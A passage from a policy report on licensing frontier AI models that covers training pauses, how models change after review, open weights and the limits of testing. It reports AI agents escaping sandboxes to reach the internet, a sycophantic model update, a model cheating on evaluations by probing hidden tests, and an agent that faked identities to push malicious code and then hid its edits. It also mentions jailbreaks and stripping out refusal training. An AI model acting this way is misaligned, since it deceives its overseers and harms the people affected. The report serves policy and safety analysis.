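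OpenAI's September pause went further because it covered internal use as well as training. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reported the pause on 26 September, and TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to the training incident of 20 September. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape from sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these flaws before it restarted.

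According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the public learned of the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks later, when OpenAI also said it had blocked the environments' access to the internet.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive phase of training, from November until at least January. The company wants to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what people intend), and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. No incident prompted the delay. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Amodei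 acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the delay, but far from all of it.

Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). That pause alone would have left the company free to train its next model on schedule.

Delaying one model by six weeks probably pushes back the models after it too, but the company can still finish as many models each year from then on. Delaying every model reduces that number. Anthropic has adopted a short delay of this kind. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model in research to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. If all capability research stopped for those two weeks, a company on a six-month cycle would finish about 7% fewer models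 a year. The real effect must be smaller, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model. Amodei wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days, which on the same extreme assumption would cut output by between a quarter and a third.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks Anthropic's steps go in the right direction but fall far short. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

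Outsiders also have little way to check a voluntary pause. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there could have legal consequences, so it probably did postpone something. But Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin training.

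## What counts as a new model when models keep changing

A permit covers what the reviewers examined. If the company then changes the product, either the old permit extends to something nobody has reviewed or the company has to apply again. Drug makers mostly avoid this problem because the drug in the pharmacy is the same as the one in the trial. AI companies often change a model after testing it, sometimes without changing its name.

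### Why drugs are easier to define

Carpenter and Ezell write that drug regulators govern the molecule even more than the firm. A molecule has a fixed structure that chemists can check, so a regulator can tell whether two companies are selling the same substance. Reviewers can also combine laboratory measurements with the experience of thousands of patients, because all the evidence concerns the same molecule. A company that wants to sell a generic can show that the generic matches the original instead of repeating the large trials.

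Even so, approving a molecule isn't enough, because the ingredients mixed with it can be deadly. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug that doctors already used widely against strep infections. The company's chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison found in antifreeze, and the company had checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to certify AI models much as regulators certify aircraft.

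The FDA therefore approves a whole product, including its inactive ingredients, manufacturing process and label. A company normally needs the agency's approval before it changes the formula. The agency has less control over how people use the drug, since American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for a purpose the FDA never reviewed. The premise that the thing reviewed stays the same therefore holds well for a drug's contents but less well for its use.

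### How a model changes after its review

Further training changes the weights themselves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing its name. The new version flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, got a much larger effect by training its V3 base model further on problems whose answers a program could check. This raised the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%, and took roughly 4% as many chip hours as V3's original training.

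Developers can change a chatbot's behaviour without retraining the model by changing its standing instructions, which most users never see. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, posted praise for Hitler. xAI blamed a change to the software and instructions around the model, said the change had been live for 16 hours, and said the underlying model was not the cause.

New tools change what a model can do. A model that only writes text can describe a cyberattack, but one with internet access and a way to run programs may be able to carry one out. Engineers use the term "scaffolding" for the software that connects a model to tools, stores its notes and lets it try again.

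A company can also use more computing power each time it runs the model, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. DeepSeek's retrained model scored 87% on the same competition when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each problem, all generated with the same weights.

In a 2023 survey of such techniques, Davidson, Denain and colleagues estimated that most of them improved performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computing would have. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The estimates came from particular tests and older models, so they don't give a general rule for converting such improvements into equivalent amounts of computing. But they make it hard to defend a permit rule based only on how much computing a change uses.

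Carpenter and Ezell point out that the company running an AI system may not have built the model. A customer might add tools or remove a safeguard, which could give regulators a reason to require approval for those changes too. But the customer often knows less about the model than its developer and has less money for testing.

Regulators could also make the opposite mistake and require a separate review of a new model that hardly needs it because it is so similar to an old one. Drug regulators have an accepted way to decide whether a generic is close enough to the original, but there is no such test for whether two AI models carry the same risks. This also makes it hard to know how far an incident with one version should count against the next. Evidence about a popular chatbot builds up much faster than evidence about a drug, because people may use the chatbot millions of times a day. That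 helps regulators find common problems, but it helps less with a rare ability that nobody has yet tried to use.

### Five changes to one model

Suppose a company gets a permit in January for a chatbot that answers questions in text. The company then changes the chatbot once a month for the next five months.

| Month | Change | If the permit covers only the weights | If the permit covers the whole system |
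|---|---|---|---|
| February | New instructions tell the model to finish tasks without asking users to confirm each step | Still valid | Lapses |
| March | The model gets internet access and can run programs | Still valid | Lapses |
| April | The model makes 64 attempts at each task instead of one | Still valid | Lapses |
| May | The company trains the model on hacking exercises, using 1% of the original computing | Lapses | Lapses |
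| June | A few hours of training stop the model from giving out a recipe for poison | Lapses | Lapses |

If the permit covered only the weights, the company could make the March change, which may be the most dangerous of the five, without review, but it would have to wait for approval to fix the poison recipe in June. If the permit covered the whole system, every change would need review, including those too small to matter. If it covered the product's name, it would never lapse, however much the model changed.

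Fresh review seems most justified in March, when the model gains a way to act on other people's computers, and in May, when it is trained in how to break into them. The February instructions are harmless for a chatbot that can only write text, but they matter much more once it can run programs. A rule that judged each change separately could miss that combination.

The regulator could avoid some of these decisions by attaching conditions to the January permit. Under the scheme in *Certified Safe*, an approved model would receive a card listing the conditions for its legal use. If the card ruled out internet access, the company would break its permit by granting it in March, and nobody would have to decide whether the model had become new. The card could also limit the number of attempts, provided reviewers had tested the model at that limit. Such conditions are less useful against further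 training, because the company could follow them all while the model learned something dangerous.

Repairs are harder to deal with. If a model is giving out a poison recipe, the company should be able to stop it without waiting months for a review. But a repair also changes the weights, and a change meant to help can cause new problems. OpenAI meant its April 2025 update to improve GPT-4o, but the update made the model sycophantic. A reasonable compromise might be to require a short automatic check before the repair is released and a full review afterwards.

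The definition also determines how much work reviewers have. In the earlier example, developers finished six models a year and an office could review four. If each model also went through five changes that needed a new review, the office would receive 36 applications a year, and its backlog would grow by 32 a year instead of two. Developers would probably respond by combining small changes into fewer updates, which would reduce the number of applications but leave known faults in place for longer.

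### Review time and product life

The FDA aims to review a standard drug in ten months, which is short compared with the ten years or more that a company can often sell a new drug under patent. AI models are overtaken much sooner. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from more than 50 tests into a single index of ability. The top model on that index changed 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and the median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about six times during a ten-month review.

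On 7 August 2025, GPT-5 took the lead in the scores that Epoch lists. A ten-month review starting that day would have ended in June 2026. By then, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 Pro had each held first place, and GPT-5 would have been released about 11 points behind the leader. Only the original GPT-4 led for longer than ten months, holding first place for 352 days from March 2023.

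The count somewhat exaggerates how often new models arrive. Epoch AI treats any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, and says several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. For example, GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by half a point, but OpenAI had described the Pro version as GPT-5 running with more computing in parallel, so the change may not have involved new weights.

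A model can also stay in use long after it loses the lead. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was ahead of it on Epoch's index by the end of June. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then brought it back within days because so many users complained. A ten-month review that began when GPT-4o came out would have ended in March 2025, and approval would still have been worth having because many months of heavy use lay ahead.

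The ten-month figure comes from drug review, and reviewing an AI model may not take as long. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release while government testers examined it. A 30-day review would take up about 60% of a seven-week lead, but a much smaller share of the time customers keep using the model.

Turnover among the leading models is therefore a weak argument against reviewing models at all. For a permit regime, a more useful comparison is between the length of a review and the time between changes. If a company changes a model every week and each change needs a 30-day review, the company will have built newer versions before each review ends.

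### Counting the computing used

The European Union has a numerical rule for modified models, though it uses the rule to assign legal duties rather than to require permits. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The Commission expects most modifications to fall below this threshold. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and new training data.

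If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing the original model took, it uses a fixed figure, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains. For a model with systemic risk, that figure is a third of 10²⁵ operations. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier training example, 10,000 chips would take almost ten days to perform that many operations.

A third of the computing used to train a very large model is still a large amount. Epoch speculatively estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Another company could add 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to a model of that size without crossing the one-third threshold, although that is more than twice the amount at which the EU presumes that a model trained from scratch poses systemic risk.

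The rule would not cover the May change, because training on hacking exercises took 1% of the original computing and the threshold is 33%. The training behind DeepSeek's jump in mathematics took roughly 4%, so it would also have fallen far below the threshold if another company had done it.

The one-third threshold may not be decisive. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, the legal test is whether a change to the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk is significant, which the Commission judges case by case. Exceeding the threshold creates a presumption that the change is significant. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes training computing as an "imperfect proxy" for ability and leaves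 room for other criteria. A regulator could perhaps treat the May change as significant if another company made it, but the company would get little warning of that from the threshold.

If the original developer made the change, the threshold wouldn't apply. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that everything a developer does to its model after the first large training run is part of the same model's life, including fine-tuning after release. This makes sense because the developer's duties continue throughout that life, and it can't escape them by claiming the model hasn't changed. But if a legislature copied the rule into a permit system, one approval could cover years of further training by the same company.

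### Judging the effect

American aviation rules classify a design change by its effect on the aircraft. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show that the altered design still meets the safety rules. Manufacturers can often approve minor changes through a method already agreed with the Federal Aviation Administration. If a change is so extensive that the agency would have to re-examine almost the entire design, the manufacturer needs a new certificate.

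Under such a rule, the May change would be major despite using little computing, because training a model to break into computers would have an appreciable effect on safety. The March change would be major for the same reason, even though the weights stayed the same. The rule fits AI much better than a computing threshold, as long as someone recognises the effect before the company goes ahead with the change.

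The Boeing 737 MAX shows how that can fail. The agency certified it in 2017 as a change to a design first approved in 1967. During development, Boeing gave a piece of flight-control software more power to push the aircraft's nose down and let it act in more situations. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key certification engineers at the agency said they hadn't known about the revision. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

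Boeing revised the software while reviewers were still examining the whole aircraft, so it didn't get the revision through by calling it minor after approval. The case still shows a weakness in any rule that depends on a change's effects. A small software change can be dangerous because of how it interacts with the rest of the system, and the regulator may learn of the danger only if the company understands and reports it. AI developers are in a worse position than aircraft engineers here, since they have to test for a model's new abilities and can't calculate them from the design of a training run.

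### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already reviews products that contain changing AI models. For example, the maker of a medical device that uses AI to look for signs of stroke on brain scans might want to retrain the model as new scanners come into use. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker can submit a plan for such changes with its application for the device. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without applying again.

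The plan describes each change, how the maker will develop and test it, and what risks it could bring. For the stroke device, the maker might plan to add scans from two new machines and promise not to use the retrained version unless it finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a change needs a new submission if it falls outside the plan or fails the plan's tests. The maker also can't use a plan to give the device a different purpose, and the FDA has to review most changes to the plan.

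Healthcare Dive reports that the agency has authorised plans in each of its three main approval routes for devices, so the method works in practice for at least some products. But those plans are narrow. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), which discusses an earlier version of the guidance, notes that the agency recommends only a "limited number" of specifically described changes in each plan.

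Under a plan of this kind, the company would not have had permission to make the May change unless hacking exercises were on the list. The regulator wouldn't have needed to know how much computing the training used or predict what the model would learn from it. The plan could also list urgent repairs, such as the one in June, and let them go ahead after a fixed set of tests.

It would be difficult to write such a plan for a general-purpose model. The stroke device has one purpose, and its maker can measure whether retraining helped. A chatbot's purpose might be to answer questions and write code, which is broad enough to include much of hacking. Developers also train models on huge mixtures of tasks, so a plan that permitted "more coding exercises" could allow the training that the regulator wanted to review. If the plan listed every exercise, the company would soon need to change it and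 would have to return to the reviewers each time.

The test for accepting a change would have to be different too. Checking that the new version still does its job is enough for the stroke device, but a company changing a frontier model would also have to look for abilities it hadn't tried to create. The new version could pass every coding test in the plan and still be much better than the old one at breaking into computers, and the company would find out only if it had included a test for that.

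## Open weights and models from other countries

Refusing to approve a drug protects patients only if they can't easily get it elsewhere. Drug regulators usually manage to keep a refused drug scarce. An AI regulator could do the same with a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights on its own computers, but would have much more trouble with an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

### What a regulator can take back

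Frances Kelsey never approved thalidomide, but some Americans took it because the company that hoped to sell it had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors, supposedly for trials. The FDA later counted 17 American children with birth defects linked to the drug. Once the danger was known, FDA inspectors visited doctors and collected the tablets they still had. They could do this because the tablets were in particular places and nobody could make more without a factory.

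The FDA can withdraw an approved drug, and foreign drug makers need its approval just as American ones do. The agency inspects factories abroad, and officials can detain shipments of unapproved drugs at the border. Small parcels of pills bought online often get through, but a company that wants hospitals to use its drug has to apply for approval.

Aviation regulators rely more on each other. European officials certify a new Airbus first, and the Federal Aviation Administration then checks their work and issues its own certificate before an American airline can fly the aircraft. Each country can still act alone. After the second 737 MAX crash in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. Boeing couldn't get around the Chinese order, because any airliner flying to China has to land at an airport where officials can enforce it.

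A hosted model, which customers use through the developer's service, is even easier to withdraw than a drug. The developer can switch it off for everyone at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June. It can also ban a user or fix a safeguard that someone has bypassed.

Permit-based oversight does not work for weights that people have already downloaded. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, control access or withdraw the model. People can copy the file for almost nothing, send it abroad without going through customs and run it unobserved on private computers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open weights that Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI also signed,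 concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace.

### Safeguards that users can remove

A developer can build some protection into the weights before publishing them, usually through refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. This mostly leaves the knowledge needed to answer those requests in place. Someone who has the weights can often undo refusal training with a small amount of further training.

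*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) listed this among the risks that existing rules weren't equipped to handle, and tests in 2026 found the same weakness. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse, but its testers had little need to reverse it in DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model occasionally refused a hacking task, and they got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, refused none of the hacking or biology tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

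Closed models have weak safeguards too. Another non-profit, Far.ai, found hundreds of general-purpose tricks for getting past the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models for every user. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version, and somebody who wants to use the old one for an attack has no reason to switch.

Leaving a dangerous ability out of a model should be a more lasting safeguard than teaching the model to refuse, because anyone who wants to restore the ability must supply the missing material and pay for the training. Some Chinese developers have begun to try this. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced the hacking abilities of their latest models before releasing them in the autumn of 2026. Xiaojian Li, who founded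 an AI safety company, told them that removing such material from training was a good compromise but couldn't eliminate the risk. Hacking may be especially hard to leave out because it draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Most recent estimates put open-weight models several months behind closed ones. If the gap were years, a regulator could concentrate on the closed models and worry less about copies.

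Epoch AI calculated that open models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. They used a lenient test, counting the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

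The true gap may be larger still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Epoch also can't count models that the leading companies haven't released.

AISI tested only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on hacking for the next version, GLM-5.3.

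| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, internal tests of 2025 models | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

These figures don't show a clear trend. Epoch found that the gap in general ability grew slightly, while AISI found that the gap in hacking ability shrank, and the two organisations use different tests. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. According to The Decoder, AISI and the American testing office CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer open model, was well ahead of GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

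### What the lag does to a long review

Suppose a regulator delays the release of a closed model by six months, and an open model of equal ability appears after four. The review keeps that level of ability from the public for four months. For the last two months it withholds little, because anyone can download the open model. It may also do some harm, since people who would have used the closed model through a monitored service have only the unmonitored open one.

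This calculation assumes that the open developer works at the same pace whether or not the closed model is out. But the four-month lag is measured from the closed model's release, which may help rivals by showing them what is possible and letting them copy some of the model's abilities through distillation. If a share *k* of the review's delay passes on to the open developer, the open equivalent appears after 4 + 6*k* months. That is month four if the open developer doesn't depend on the release at all, and month ten if it depends on it completely, in which case the review delays both models by its full length. The two models come out together when *k* is one third.

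Nobody has measured *k*. Fraza, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Reuters report of 26 November, says that Anthropic had detected nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and that the developers named included Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM. The Chinese companies denied some of the accusations or didn't comment. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* says the lag could be about nine months if defences against distillation hold and chips remain scarce. With a nine-month lag, a six-month review would end before the open equivalent appeared, whatever the value of *k*. But the nine-month figure is a forecast, and it combines the effects of distillation defences and chip scarcity.

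A shortage of reviewers makes the leak worse. In the earlier example, a model finished after three years had to wait 18 months for its review to start. Independent open developers would match it 14 months before the review started, or eight months before even if they inherited a third of the delay. A 30-day review would end long before any of the estimated lags had passed.

AISI treats the months before an open model matches a closed one as time for defenders to prepare. A review that also kept defenders from using the closed model would waste much of that time.

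### An argument for permits and an argument against them

Nobody can recall model weights once they are published. Some people infer from this that a government should examine open-weight models especially carefully before release, while others draw the seemingly conflicting conclusion that it is pointless for one country to try.

The case for examining open-weight models before release rests on how long a mistake would expose the public to danger. If reviewers approve a hosted model and discover a serious danger three months later, the public has been exposed for three months. With published weights, the exposure would continue indefinitely. Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with wider access depending on demonstrated safety, so that developers can find problems while they can still act on them.

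In 2026, the US government's voluntary testing scheme apparently leaves out open-weight models. MacCarthy (2026) criticises this choice in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. He gives the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy argues that it would be strange if doing so excused the newer model from testing.

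One objection is that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless when a user can strip them out in minutes. MacCarthy replies that people can remove safeguards from closed models too. This understates the difference, because the developer of a closed model can detect and stop some of the people who try. A better reply is that reviewers can test the model with its safeguards removed. Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI did roughly this by training them to be as dangerous as it could and measuring the result.

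The case against a national permit starts with how easily models can be copied. Tony Peng, a journalist whom MacCarthy quotes, says that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy answers that people made the same argument against gun control. He also points out that users need somewhere to download a model and somewhere to run it, and that American law can reach both Hugging Face and the large cloud companies.

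The largest models are hard to run at home, but this obstacle is temporary. Z.ai is building a model with about three trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. At one byte each, they would fill three terabytes, or the memory of nearly a hundred good home graphics cards. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, and a criminal who can't wait can rent computers in a country that has no ban.

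Guns are also a poor comparison, since each one has to be manufactured. Pirated films are a closer one, and bans have made them less convenient to get but not rare. Banning a dangerous model would keep most businesses from using it, as MacCarthy says, but a small group planning an attack needs only one copy. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers have already used DeepSeek's open model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

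The two conclusions are compatible. A country that requires approval can prevent its own developers from irreversibly releasing a model. This helps most when no foreign developer has published an equally capable one, and much less once one has. A national permit can therefore hold back only the capabilities that no one abroad has yet released openly, which on current estimates amount to several months of progress.

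### The case for publishing weights

Supporters of open weights would say that a longer hold might do harm. The letter Microsoft published in July 2026 makes three main claims: outside researchers can examine open models and find faults that a company would miss or hide, competition keeps prices down and power spread out, and defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It also warns that a few closed providers would become single points of failure.

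Its signatories include companies that sell chips and cloud computing, which earn money when other firms run their own models. AISI, which has no such interest, agrees about some of the benefits of open weights. Users can run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and the developer can't change or discontinue it. AISI's own researchers need access to weights for certain kinds of safety research.

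Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week and a hospital can't. Some evidence from October supports him. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Everyone in that experiment had the same model, but the attacker only needed to read the fix, while the defenders had to wait for an update.

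An essay in Just Security says that ending American open releases probably wouldn't slow China and would shift the rest of the world towards Chinese models, because most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to build their own. American companies already use Chinese models. Airbnb runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The plan it describes would make such companies disclose this on their websites, which is far milder than a ban.

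This argument is strong against a ban on publishing but weaker against a review that most models would pass, because a month's delay is unlikely to make a university choose a different supplier.

### Hassabis's plan and developers abroad

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a review that would treat open and closed models alike. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to TechCentral, developers would at first volunteer their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, whatever its country of origin and whether its weights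 were open or closed. Start-ups and academic projects below the frontier would be exempt.

The second stage would be full market approval. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that the body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if dangers grew. The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan, and Elon Musk called it a good starting point. The White House seemed less keen on anything compulsory. Sriram Krishnan, its senior AI adviser until the end of June, had told the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI".

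Hassabis didn't explain how an American body would make a Chinese developer submit a model. Foreign drug makers submit their drugs to the FDA because they want American sales. A Chinese AI company that sells hosted access to Americans has the same reason to comply. But one that gives its weights away could skip the test and lose those sales, and people everywhere could still download the model. The body could forbid American cloud providers to run it, which would give the rule some force against businesses. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, says international standards bodies in finance worked because non-compliance carried real penalties.

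The United States can also slow foreign models by restricting the computing that trains them. On 19 November the Commerce Department began requiring licences when foreign data centres provide large amounts of advanced American computing to companies from countries such as China. Reuters' sources expect this to push Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027. Moonshot reportedly fears that the time between its major model releases could grow from six months to a year or more. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work if governments apply them at the right points, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

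Beijing may also restrict open releases for its own reasons. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) notes that Xi Jinping praised openness in a July speech but also called for security and control. Webster concludes that the government had not decided how to balance them. In October, China's commerce ministry proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and "world-leading" language models could face restrictions too. Alibaba then released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. If the United States and China both held back their most dangerous models, a refusal in either country would have much more effect, because the strongest open models now come mostly from those two countries.

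Theft could undermine the refusal of a permit even if every government cooperated, because a model that fails its review still exists on the developer's computers. The developer may not notice the theft, since it keeps its own copy. Hassabis wants frontier developers to bring their internal security up to standard and vet key staff, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. Companies can do little once their weights leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and within about a week someone posted them online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them.

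## What reviewers can learn by testing a model

Refusing permits to dangerous models protects people only if reviewers can tell which models are dangerous. The FDA's extra reviewers shortened the wait for new drugs because they already knew what to look for in an application. People who test AI models often don't know what to look for, and even when they do, they can find the results hard to interpret.

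### Harms that reviewers can count and harms they can't

Many drugs put a heavy load on the liver, so reviewers know to look for liver damage. Doctors can define it, detect it and count the patients who have it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that specialists also know what it can lead to, including how likely a patient is to need a transplant or die. Cancer medicine has a subfield devoted to the damage that cancer drugs do to the heart.

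Counting lets reviewers put an upper limit on the rate of a harm even when no cases have appeared. If each patient has a probability *p* of liver failure, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* patients is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failures therefore suggests that the true rate is below one in 1,000. This assumes that later patients will resemble those in the trial and that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's.

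Reviewers of an AI model may be able to name a harm but have no basis for giving it a probability. The economist Frank Knight called this "uncertainty" to distinguish it from "risk", where the odds are known. For example, nobody has a record of past cases from which to calculate how likely a given model is to help someone release a pathogen.

Reviewers may also fail to think of the harm. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into behaving badly, has the same weakness because testers try only what they can imagine.

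Carpenter and Ezell think this mismatch with the well-defined risks of drug review is perhaps the greatest obstacle to an FDA for AI. But they don't want regulators to act on the worst scenario anyone can imagine. Somebody could imagine a catastrophe for any model, so a regulator that refused models on that basis would approve none.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon. METR gives a model software tasks that take people different lengths of time, then estimates the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person ten hours. The figure doesn't measure how long the model itself can run, as eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

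When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model often cheated. In one task it used its trial submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. Its estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how METR treated those attempts.

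| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The middle interval runs from less than two working days to about five and a half years of full-time work.

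How evaluators count cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success and 67% if the evaluators discard those attempts. None of these figures is obviously right, because a model that cheats may be unable to do the task honestly or may just have found a quicker way. In Sol's case, discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several long tasks, the kind it most needed for estimating a long horizon.

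METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. METR had a stronger basis for judging an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon it estimated at 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range is also wide, but METR didn't need to narrow it to judge the model low-risk. If a regulator refused permits to models with horizons above 50 hours, Sol would get a permit under METR's usual method but not under the other two.

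### Unrequested actions in AISI's tests

A month later, AISI's testers found harmful behaviour they hadn't set out to measure. They were comparing two simulated networks by having agents attack them, and ran 122 attempts with seven models. The agents had internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

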